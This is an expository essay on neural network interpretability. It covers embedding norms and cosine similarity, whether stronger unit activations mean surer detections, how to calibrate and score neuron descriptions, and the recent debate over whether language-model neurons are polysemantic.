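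Vector length does not mean the same thing in every model. Rarer words have a larger information gain, so they should tend to have longer vectors in word2vec. In BERT, however, Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues found that frequent words had longer vectors on average.

In some image networks, the length of an image's vector reflects how familiar the image is to the network. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that learn without labels, by giving two altered copies of the same photograph vectors with a high cosine. The training objective depends only on cosines, but training still changes the norms. Lengthening a vector has no effect on its cosines, so each training step pushes at right angles to the vector, which makes it longer. By Pythagoras' theorem, a push of length 1 turns a vector of norm 3 into one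 of norm √10, or about 3.16. Photographs that resemble many others receive more pushes in a consistent direction, so their vectors should grow longest. This account is idealised, because all the vectors come from the same shared weights, and most training also includes a penalty that shrinks those weights.

The experiments fitted the prediction. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, vectors were slightly shorter for new photographs from the same ten categories than for the training photographs, and much shorter for photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. Photographs with longer vectors were also easier to classify from their nearest neighbours. About 50 people had labelled each CIFAR-10 test photograph, and they agreed with each other more often when its vector was long. Draganov and colleagues have no theorem linking vector length to accuracy, and they list the link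 as an open question. But if the pattern holds, two photographs can have a cosine of 0.9 whether the network was trained on many images like them or hardly any, and only the lengths of their vectors distinguish the two cases.

### Why similar words get similar vectors

For all these distortions, cosines between word vectors often agree quite well with human judgement, even though word2vec fits only the dot products of word vectors with context vectors, which approximate pointwise mutual information (PMI). Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2018), in *What the Vec?*, explain the link through the full list of a word's PMI values with every other word. Subtracting the list for one word from the list for another gives

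log [P(context | word 1) / P(context | word 2)]

for each context word. If two words always appear in the same company, every entry is zero. Training compresses these lists, which have as many entries as the vocabulary, into vectors with a few hundred. If the compression is linear, words with the same list get the same vector, and words with similar lists tend to get similar ones.

That accounts for small differences between vectors, but cosine similarity measures the angle between them. Allen and colleagues concede that it has "no immediate semantic interpretation" and offer a looser argument. Words related to a common theme have positive PMI with much of that theme's vocabulary, and the more of these associations two words share, the smaller the angle between their lists of PMI values. The angle between their word vectors should then be smaller too.

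They also show why a word's two vectors cannot be identical. The dot product of a word vector with itself is its squared norm, which is never negative, but a word that rarely occurs near itself has a negative PMI with itself. They illustrate the difference with an example from earlier research, in which the word vectors closest to "house" included "mansion" and "cottage", while the best-matching context vectors included "barn" and "kitchen".

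The argument depends on linear compression, but word2vec's compression is nonlinear. When Allen and colleagues trained a linear version, the score on a word similarity test rose from 0.70 to 0.79, as their account predicts. The argument also relies on one convenient choice of coordinates among the many that fit the PMI values equally well.

### Which meanings two words share

In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) broke cosine similarity into parts to show what two words have in common, which a single cosine does not show. They whitened GloVe's 300-dimensional vectors, then rotated them with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for axes that are as statistically independent as possible. The rotation leaves every cosine unchanged, and many of the resulting axes had a recognisable theme. They then scaled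 each vector to norm 1, so that the cosine was a sum of one product per axis, which they interpreted as a sum of shared meanings.

"Ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine of 0.485. On an axis whose top words concern the spectrum, their values are 0.535 and 0.554, and the product, 0.296, makes up 61% of the cosine. The next largest product, from a chemistry axis, is 0.030. For unrelated words, each value has a standard deviation of about 1/√300, so the product of two has a standard deviation of about 1/300, or 0.003. The similarity between "ultraviolet" and "spacecraft" comes mostly from a different axis, one about space, which contributes 0.155 of their cosine of 0.260.

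This reading depends on the choice of axes. With principal components, another rotation of the same whitened vectors, the cosine is still 0.485 but no axis stands out. Yamagiwa and colleagues also point out that their cosines differ from those of the original vectors, that people have to name the axes by reading the top words, and that some axes are hard to name. They mainly used GloVe because cosine similarity works well for it. The approach also worked on GPT-2, where an axis for light supplied about a third of the total (0.186 of 0.576) for the same two words in one sentence.

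### Distance along a curve

Some features vary continuously, such as the date or the colour of an object, and a network may represent their values along a curve through several dimensions. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) relate cosine similarity to length along such a curve. They assume that the cosine between the representations of two nearby values falls as the values move apart. If the values differ by a small amount s, the cosine is then roughly 1 − ks² for some constant k. For vectors of norm 1, the squared distance is therefore roughly 2ks² and the distance roughly √(2k) s. A longer stretch of the curve is made up of many such short steps, so its length is also √(2k) times the total change in the feature.

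Modell and colleagues tested this with dates and colours in an OpenAI text-embedding model, and with the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2. To estimate distances along each curve, they linked every vector to its nearest neighbours and added up the links on the shortest route. For dates, these distances had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them around the yearly cycle. Colours fitted a colour wheel only weakly. GPT-2's years were in almost perfect order, but equal intervals of time did not cover equal distances along the curve. The fit was much better, with a correlation of 0.99, when they replaced each year with the logarithm of the number of years from then until 2019, when GPT-2 was released. On that scale, 1990 and 1999 are nearly five times as far apart as 1900 and 1909.

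The 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers adopted the logarithmic scale after the plain one failed. The text embeddings also fitted only after they were reduced from 3,072 dimensions to a few principal components, and the discarded components often had clear structure. Even for dates, the cosines of distant pairs did not track how far apart the dates were. This is consistent with the theory, which makes its assumption only about nearby values. A cosine can therefore identify the dates closest to 1 January, but finding the distance from 1 January to 1 June requires adding up the steps along the curve.

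## Whether a stronger activation is a surer detection

We can test the evidence view by grouping inputs that give a unit roughly the same activation. If the view is right, the groups with larger activations should have a larger share of inputs with the feature. The amount view predicts instead that, among inputs that have the feature, those with larger activations have more of it.

A rising share of true cases is also consistent with the amount view. Suppose a unit correctly measures the amount of a feature, apart from small errors caused by interference from other features. Many of its weak activations will be only interference, but few of its strong ones will be, so the share of true cases will rise with activation. To distinguish the views, we also have to check whether the degree of the feature rises with activation among inputs that clearly have it.

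### One feature from its weakest activations to its strongest

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, measured the share of true cases for a few SAE features from a one-layer language model. They picked features that were easy to check, such as one that responded to Arabic script, which a program can recognise from its character codes. They scored each token by how much more probable it was in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole, and compared the scores with the feature's activations.

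| Tokens | Share in Arabic script | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.13% | 1 to 768 | −6.6 |
| Weakest activations | 25% | 1 to 3 | −1.1 |
| Activations above 5 | 98% | 49 to 1 | 3.9 |

Even the feature's weakest activations are strong evidence of Arabic script, multiplying its odds by about 256. Three-quarters of these weak activations are still false detections because the script is so rare. Of all the feature's activations, 81% were correct detections.

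A token is either in Arabic script or not, so the rising share cannot come from a growing amount of Arabic script. This fits the evidence view. But Bricken and colleagues also suggested that a learned feature might point at a slight angle to the correct direction. Other features would then cause small false readings, and the feature would be more reliable at high activations because false readings are rarely that large.

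The labels can also be wrong. The group's test for DNA sequences missed "TGG AGT" because it contains a space. When they inspected examples where the test and the DNA feature disagreed, the feature was right in all but two. So some of the apparent errors at low activations were errors in the test.

A feature's activation can be zero even when the text contains what the feature detects. The Arabic feature did not fire on several examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", where another Arabic feature fired instead. When the model's vocabulary split one Arabic character into two tokens, the feature typically fired only on the second.

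One of the researchers looked beyond these hand-picked cases by scoring 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which. Each interval covered one-eleventh of a unit's range. Stronger activations fitted the proposed description better than weaker ones. But the median neuron scored zero, which meant the researcher could not guess what it detected. We cannot ask whether a stronger activation of such a neuron is a surer detection until someone proposes a feature it might detect.

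### What the top examples leave out

Many descriptions of units are based only on the inputs that activate them most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed that this can be misleading in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and recorded the final layer's 768-number vector for each sentence. Their "neurons" are the entries of this vector, not MLP neurons.

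In a collection of Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with dates. In novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

They also found patterns in the top ten sentences for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets of ten sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be similar and share a theme. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space, so the theme changes with the collection. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit detects that pattern.

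Bolukbasi and colleagues then divided each neuron's full range of activations into fifths and counted how often each of 915 common words appeared in each fifth. Within a single collection, the count rose or fell steadily for 23–30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% if the order were random. Only 1.6% of pairs showed a steady trend in the same direction in all four collections. This is still far more than chance would produce, so some neurons do track something general, but most trends found in one collection do not hold in all the others.

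Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect its top examples account for. They silenced each unit of the image classifier ResNet-50 in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each photograph in a test set. Loss measures error and is large when the network gives the correct answer a low probability.

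| Photographs, ranked by activation | Share of the unit's total effect | Effect per photograph, relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.6 |
| Top 2% | 10% | 5.1 |
| Top 10% | 31% | 3.1 |
| Top half | 77% | 1.5 |
| Bottom half | 23% | 0.45 |

A photograph in the top 0.2% contributes much more to the unit's effect than an average one, but there are so few of them that nearly all of the effect comes from other photographs. The top 10% accounted for more of the effect in later layers (39%) than in the first (12%). These figures include both helpful and harmful changes, so they show that weaker activations influence the output, but not that weaker activations are correct detections.

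A unit's weaker activations can also indicate something different from its stronger ones. One unit in ResNet-50 responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. The share of snow scenes rises with this unit's activation, but the share of dogs must rise and then fall, so a very strong activation is evidence against a dog. Another unit responded mostly to birds, but to different types at different activations. The amount view does not fit this unit well if the description is "bird", because one species is not more of a bird than another.

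Oikarinen and Weng proposed describing a unit's activation as a weighted sum of the probabilities of several concepts. Suppose the snow unit's activation were three times the probability of snow plus the probability of a dog. The activation would then be 1 if the probability of a dog were 1 and that of snow were 0, but also if the probability of snow were 1/3 and that of a dog were 0. Although each term would measure the certainty of one concept, the activation as a whole would not.

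### Silencing weak activations

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire argued that language models depend mainly on their neurons' strong activations. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They concluded that the stronger an activation is, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely people can describe it.

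Part of the first conclusion follows from arithmetic. A weak activation adds less of the neuron's output vector, so it can have little effect even if it is a perfectly reliable sign of a feature. The silencing experiment measures how much the model uses weak activations, but finding out how often they are correct requires labeled inputs.

The result need not conflict with Oikarinen and Weng's, because they ranked photographs for a single unit, while Goodfire ranked neurons on a single token. In Goodfire's ranking, a neuron at its maximum of 1 could fall below a neuron at 2 that often reaches 10. Goodfire also silenced many neurons together, which lets their effects cancel, whereas Oikarinen and Weng added up the sizes of the individual effects.

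A small rise in average loss can also come from a large rise on a few tokens. If a model's loss is 2, a 2.9% rise adds 0.058. Every token's probability could have fallen by about 6%, or one token in 100 could have become about 330 times less probable while the rest were unaffected.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the experiment to 23 models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep for a fixed 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about twenty times as many per token. The same thing happened in all four families of dense models, which use every neuron on every token.

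| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The falling share suggests that a larger model can do without a larger fraction of its weak activations. But the number of neurons still rises, so anyone who wants to explain a prediction completely has more of them to account for. Some of the rise may come from how the experiment sets its limit. Larger models usually have a lower loss, and 2.9% of a lower loss is a smaller absolute error, so the limit is stricter for them.

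Goodfire's 7.8% also leaves out the shared expert, an MLP that processes every token and that the researchers left unchanged. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert's neurons, it calculated that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When it ranked all the neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the same limit. This weakens the 7.8% figure, but the main finding still holds, since the model can lose most of its weak activations with little effect.

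In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that the experts' neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the effect came from sorting the tokens. Sorting changes how common a feature is among the tokens that reach a neuron, and therefore how certain a detection is. Suppose an activation multiplies the odds of a feature by 10. If the feature is present in 20% of those tokens, the activation raises its probability to 71%. If it is present in 0.1% of them, the probability rises only to 1%. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the Qwen model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

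### The unit's certainty and the model's certainty

A unit can detect its feature with high confidence even when the model gives no single answer a high probability. After "She ate an", a unit that detects that the next word begins with a vowel could do so with near certainty, while the model's probability is still split among "apple", "orange" and "egg".

When entropy neurons fire strongly, they make the model less confident by acting through the final normalisation. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* how these neurons do this without favouring any token. In the smallest GPT-2 model, they write almost entirely into about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, where the output embeddings have almost no component.

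To confirm the role of the normalisation, the group set each neuron's activation to its average and measured the change in the model's loss. They then repeated the test with the normalisation held constant. This made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction.

When a passage repeats itself, entropy neurons reduce the model's confidence that the repetition will continue. This makes the predictions slightly worse when the model is right, but avoids a large penalty when it is wrong. The activation of such a neuron might be a very reliable sign that the model should hedge, but reading it as the model's confidence would be wrong, because a stronger activation lowers that confidence.

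Stolfo and colleagues also discovered token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. If one adds 0.1 times the log-frequency, it doubles a word's probability relative to that of a word 1,000 times rarer, because 1,000^0.1 is about 2. This moves the prediction towards overall word frequencies, which the model defaults to when it is very uncertain.

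A confident model can also be wrong. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the residual streams of 11 language models to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The probes' area under the ROC curve (AUC) ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. For four of the models, the researchers also tested the models' own estimates of whether an answer was true, which had an AUC of only 0.44 to 0.64.

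The probes had no such advantage on ordinary questions, where one model's own judgement did about as well. Misconceptions are a special case because the model's output confidence is high for the wrong answer.

This sign of correctness occupied between two and eight dimensions of the residual stream, rather than being the activation of a single unit, and individual SAE features each explained less than 6% of the variance. Adding the probe's direction to the residual stream of Qwen2-7B reduced the model's error rate from 56% to 52%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 61%, so the model uses this information to some extent. The probe-training experiments gave the models ready-made answers, and the results might differ for answers that the models write themselves.

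In *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a small Qwen3 model answer each problem from a mathematics competition 64 times and counted the neurons whose contribution to each answer exceeded a threshold. The count was higher when the model was less certain of its next token. Correct answers used fewer neurons than incorrect ones, possibly because the model switched strategy less often. Correct answers also tended to share the same neurons.

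| Way of choosing among 64 answers | Mathematics | Code (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all answers | 74.6% | 61.9% |
| Most common answer | 86.7% | Not applicable |
| Fewest active neurons | 85.0% | 58.1% |
| Most overlap with similar answers | 85.0% | 61.7% |

Both neuron-based methods did nearly as well as a majority vote in mathematics, but neither beat the average on this coding test. Choosing the answer with the fewest active neurons did worse than average on two other coding tests as well. The number of active neurons therefore seems to be a useful sign of correctness only for some tasks. Because that number is a property of thousands of neurons together, none of these results implies that a particular neuron fires more strongly when the model is right.

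### How to calibrate a unit

A researcher can calibrate a unit's activations by measuring how often the feature is present at each level of activation, much as a meteorologist checks whether it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. The researcher writes down what the unit is supposed to detect, divides its activations into bands and draws a random sample of inputs from each band, because strong activations are rare and a simple random sample would contain few of them. Someone who cannot see the activations then labels whether each input has the feature. For a gated neuron, positive and negative activations need separate bands.

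Here is an invented example for a unit that fires on 20,000 tokens in a million.

| Activation | Tokens in band | Share with the feature | Log-odds | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 16,000 | 10% | −2.2 | 1,600 |
| 1 to 2 | 3,000 | 27% | −1.0 | 810 |
| 2 to 3 | 800 | 55% | 0.2 | 440 |
| Above 3 | 200 | 80% | 1.4 | 160 |

The share rises with activation, as the evidence view predicts. The log-odds rise almost linearly, by about 1.2 from each band to the next. For this unit, we could therefore convert an activation into log-odds with a scale and an offset, which is the most we can expect from a hidden unit under the evidence view. If the log-odds rose unevenly, a stronger activation would still be a surer detection, but we would need a curve to convert it into log-odds.

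Over all its activations, the unit is right only 15% of the time, because most of them are weak. Looking only at the top band, where it is right 80% of the time, would overstate its reliability. Ignoring activations below 3 would make the unit reliable but would miss 95% of the true cases on which it fires.

With 100 labels per band, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to show the trend, but not to measure how many cases the unit misses. If none of 100 sampled tokens with an activation of zero had the feature, the true share could still be as high as 3%, or 29,400 missed cases, nearly ten times as many as the unit finds. A better way to measure misses is to start from known cases of the feature and count how many make the unit fire.

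Testing the amount view requires further labels. For an anger feature, the labeller could rate how angry each clearly angry passage is. If the ratings rise with activation, the unit measures an amount. If the ratings don't rise with activation but the share of passages that are angry does, the activation is better read as evidence that a passage is angry.

The researcher should repeat the calibration on other data. Suppose the feature is ten times rarer there, but the unit responds in the same way to inputs with and without it. Every log-odds value then falls by about 2.3, and the share in the top band drops from 80% to about 29%. The line keeps its slope, so correcting for the new frequency is enough. The researcher can check this directly by comparing the distributions of activations with and without the feature. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni,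 Haider and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for SAE features and the original models' neurons.

A change of slope is more serious, because the same increase in activation no longer provides the same amount of evidence. The relation can also reverse. Cho and colleagues took probes trained on misconceptions and tested them on HaluEval, a different set of questions and answers. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.18 and 0.47, so a higher reading tended to mean a wrong answer. Probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the activations did contain the information, but in a different direction.

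The choice of data matters most to people who use units as warning signs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations. A unit calibrated on everyday text may have quite different error rates there, and researchers may have few examples of those situations to label.

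## Whether one unit answers to one feature

Calibrating a unit assumes someone has already found the feature it detects. Researchers have long doubted that most units have one. They call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. By 2023, many had given up on neurons and turned to learned directions such as SAE features. Cammarata argued in October 2026 that they gave up too early, because about 90% of neuron poles in a modern language model have one main job. Judging this dispute requires a way to score the claim that a unit detects a feature, and several common scores can be high even when the claim is badly wrong.

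### Scoring a description

A description such as "text about dogs" predicts which inputs will make a unit fire. Its precision is the share of dog texts on which the unit fires, and its recall is the share of the unit's firings that occur on dog texts. Network Dissection, a method Bau and colleagues introduced for image networks in 2017, combines the two in one overlap score, which is the area that the unit and label share divided by the total area they cover.

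In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron from passages that activated it, then use only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. They scored each description by how closely the predictions followed the real activations. The test passages included both random ones and those that activated the neuron most. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that, for a neuron that rarely fires, such a score mainly tests whether the description separates large activations from zero.

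Predicting activations across their whole range is much harder. Suppose a neuron fires with probability p, and its activations when it fires have mean m and standard deviation s. A description that identifies every firing but always predicts the strength m explains this share of the variance:

(1 − p)m² / [(1 − p)m² + s²].

If most firings are weak and a few are very strong, s can be as large as m. The share is then just under half, even though the description is always right about when the neuron fires.

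*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen et al., 2025) brings 19 evaluation methods into one framework and proposes two sanity checks. The Missing Labels Test removes many of the labels that mark where a concept occurs, and the Extra Labels Test adds many incorrect ones. A good method's score should fall in both cases.

To see how a score can fail, suppose a neuron fires on the 100 inputs out of 10,000 that mention dogs. The correct description picks out exactly those 100. A too-narrow description picks out a random half of them, and a too-broad one picks out all 100 plus 100 others.

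| Score | Correct description | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Overlap | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy on 100 firing and 100 random silent inputs | 100% | 75% | 99.5% |

Only the overlap score falls substantially in both cases. The area under the ROC curve barely changes when labels are missing, because the 50 unlabelled firings are few among 9,950 unlabelled inputs. The score in the last row barely changes when there are extra labels, because a random sample of 100 silent inputs contains only about one input with an extra label. Oikarinen and colleagues found that both of these methods failed the checks they ran, as did looking only at highly activating inputs, which measures recall alone. They advise against relying on any of the three by itself.

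### Predicting rare firings

A description can be right 95% of the time and still be nearly useless for predicting when a neuron fires. Suppose the neuron fires on 1 passage in 1,000, and the description gives the right answer for 95% of firing passages and 95% of silent ones. In a million passages, the results would be:

| | Neuron fires | Neuron is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Description predicts firing | 950 | 49,950 |
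| Description predicts silence | 50 | 949,050 |

The description predicts 50,900 firings, but only 950 of them, about 2%, are real. For 90% of its predicted firings to be real at the same recall, it could be wrong on only about one silent passage in 9,500. A small test cannot establish an error rate that low. Even if the description made no mistakes on 100 silent passages, its true error rate on such passages could still be as high as 3%, which would leave its precision at about 3%.

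Accuracy on ordinary text doesn't reveal the problem, because a description that always predicts silence is right 99.9% of the time. Researchers can avoid this by testing equal numbers of firing and silent passages, but the resulting accuracy is ambiguous. An accuracy of 95% could come from the description in the table, or from one that misses 10% of firings but whose predicted firings are all real. To judge how far to trust a description, we need its separate error rates on firing and silent passages, and how often the neuron fires.

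### The evidence that neurons mix features

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, as Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported in *Zoom In*. Bricken and colleagues found another in their one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

"Towards Monosemanticity" also looked for neurons that matched its SAE features. One feature responded to base64, which writes computer data as a string of letters and digits. The closest neuron's activations had a correlation of only 0.18 with the feature's, and the neuron also fired on code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. For a feature that responded to Hebrew, the best correlation was 0.1, and no neuron in the model had Hebrew script among its top examples.

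In the group's blind ratings, the median neuron scored 0 out of a possible 14, and the median interval of an SAE feature's activations scored 12. The score depended on the rater's confidence in a description, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the unit's effect on the output. Blind ratings across each unit's whole range of activations are stronger evidence than scattered examples, but these ratings are one person's judgement of a very small model with 512 neurons.

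Bills and colleagues tested far more neurons, about 307,000 in GPT-2. GPT-4's descriptions explained more than half the variance for 5,203 of them, or 1.7%. Cammarata, who started the project, calls this the project's most generous measure. But a low score can also mean that the describer failed. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have unrelated functions. It was often detecting that the word "boat" came next, and the tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

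### Mixed responses without superposition

Researchers often explain polysemantic neurons by superposition. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent more than one. But neurons can respond to a mixture of features even when there are few of them, so a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition.

In the simplest case, a layer has room for all its features, but their directions are rotated relative to the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron has an activation of 0.71 whichever feature is present, so it looks polysemantic. But the two directions are at right angles, so a unit with weights (0.71, 0.71) would read the first feature without interference from the second.

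Training can also favour a mixture directly. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. Its inputs have one of four features, A, B, C or D, all equally common, and each feature determines a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is

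¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82.

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. This is lower than the loss with a neuron that fires on only one feature, even though the polysemantic neuron combines features that may have nothing in common. The group also trained models to use very few neurons at a time, even just one, which removed superposition but did not make the neurons easy to interpret. They concluded that no such change to the architecture would give a language model neurons with one meaning each.

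A neuron can also seem polysemantic because the observer lacks the right concept. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics might see two unrelated features in a neuron that fires when a gas is heated and when two gases mix. Both processes raise entropy, so the neuron may be detecting only an increase in entropy.

These cases have different remedies. A rotation can recover features that are only misaligned with neurons, but no rotation can separate features in superposition. If the problem is a missing concept, a better description of the neuron is enough. This last possibility is central to the 2026 defence of neurons.

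### The early examples reconsidered

Cammarata now thinks that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the examples that made polysemanticity famous. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have.

Unlike "cats and cars", this explanation predicts that the neuron will respond to V shapes on other objects, and that it will respond less to cats and cars seen from angles that hide the V. Drawn shapes could test both predictions, as drawn curves did for the curve detectors. If the neuron didn't respond to most other V shapes, "V shape" would have high recall but poor precision, and the neuron would be responding to cats and cars for some other reason.

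A second example concerned superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a circuit, a group of connected neurons, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons for later neurons to use. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

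The last layer of InceptionV1 was a harder case, because almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to faults in the architecture that made the later layers overflow. After later improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, rather than combining unrelated things as superposition would predict. For example, one neuron for cars replaced several neurons for particular kinds of car.

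This argument is the most informative of the three because the architecture changes while the model's size and training data stay fixed, so a shortage of neurons alone cannot explain why the original layer was so hard to read. The argument doesn't show that superposition is absent from language models, which must represent a far wider range of things than a photo classifier.

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which suggest that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the growth of offshoots "recursive generalization". One example is the neuron that went from "iy" to "do it yourself". Cammarata also reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

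Other researchers were less convinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because someone could label nearly every neuron and still not know how they combine to produce an answer. Cammarata acknowledges that it is an open question how much these combinations matter.

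### Grouping a neuron's firings by circuit

Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, followed the essay in November 2026 with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They treat the meaning of the texts that activate a neuron as secondary. For each firing, they trace which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used the result, then group firings with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their effect, and neurons with more than one mode have only a few.

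Grouping by circuit has a clear advantage over comparing texts by eye because it uses what the model does with each firing. A neuron might respond to two subjects that look unrelated to us but always pass the same information to the same later neurons, in which case it has one mode. Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once is consistent with this.

A mode is not quite a feature, because the number of modes depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. One of the paper's neurons responds mainly to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado", so the second mode may be an offshoot of the kind that Cammarata describes. Whether the neuron then has a single function depends on whether similar spelling is enough to unite the two responses or whether they must be related in meaning.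 Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, then tested the descriptions. A judge model that saw only a description could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, they silenced a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, then replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo. They also used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

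The writing test shows that the descriptions identify something that strongly activates the neurons, but not what else activates them. The simulation test is more demanding because the predicted strengths have to work inside the model, but it covers only strong activations, where neurons are easiest to describe.

A description can score 95% or more on the detection test and still be much too broad. For example, a hypothetical neuron might fire only on passages about Colorado, which make up 1 in 2,000 passages, while 1 in 20 are about some other place in the United States. On a test with 100 passages that make the neuron fire and 100 random passages that don't, the description "American places" would correctly classify all of the first group and about 95 of the second, for an accuracy of 97.5%. In ordinary text, the neuron would fire on only about 1% of the passages where that description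 predicted it would.

Silent passages that resemble the feature, known as hard negatives, would expose the error. If the 100 silent passages were all about Utah or Texas, the same description would get every one of them wrong and its accuracy would fall to 50%, while the correct description would still score 100%. Random text can show that a description is roughly right, but hard negatives are needed to show that it isn't too broad.

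### What counts as one job

Cammarata's percentages depend on the lowest activation counted. The *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. Suppose a similar neuron fires on 1,000 passages as follows.

| Activations counted | *Titanic* | Other voyages | Steam technology | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 6 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 95% |
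| Above 3 | 180 | 90 | 30 | 60% |
| All above 0 | 250 | 400 | 350 | 40% |

If "one main job" means that at least 80% of firings belong to one group, this neuron has one main job only at the highest threshold. At the lowest threshold, the *Titanic* is not the largest group. If we treat the *Titanic* and other voyages as one subject, the largest group's share becomes 100%, 90% and 65% from the highest threshold to the lowest. The neuron then meets the definition at the middle threshold too, although only the grouping has changed.

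Cammarata says that the figure depends on both choices and on the layer, and warns against treating it as precise. In smaller samples that considered only strong activations, closer to 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata thinks the important question is why different things share a neuron, and that including weaker activations mostly adds related things. That is a weaker claim than that each neuron detects one feature, but it would still make neurons worth studying.

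Judgements of relatedness also need a control, because people are good at finding connections. If a neuron responds to lighthouses and to insurance, an imaginative reader will connect them through shipwrecks. Researchers could show readers pairs of responses, some from the same neuron and some from different neurons, without saying which are which, and ask which pairs belong together. If readers found the mismatched pairs almost as closely related as the matched ones, recursive generalisation would explain very little.

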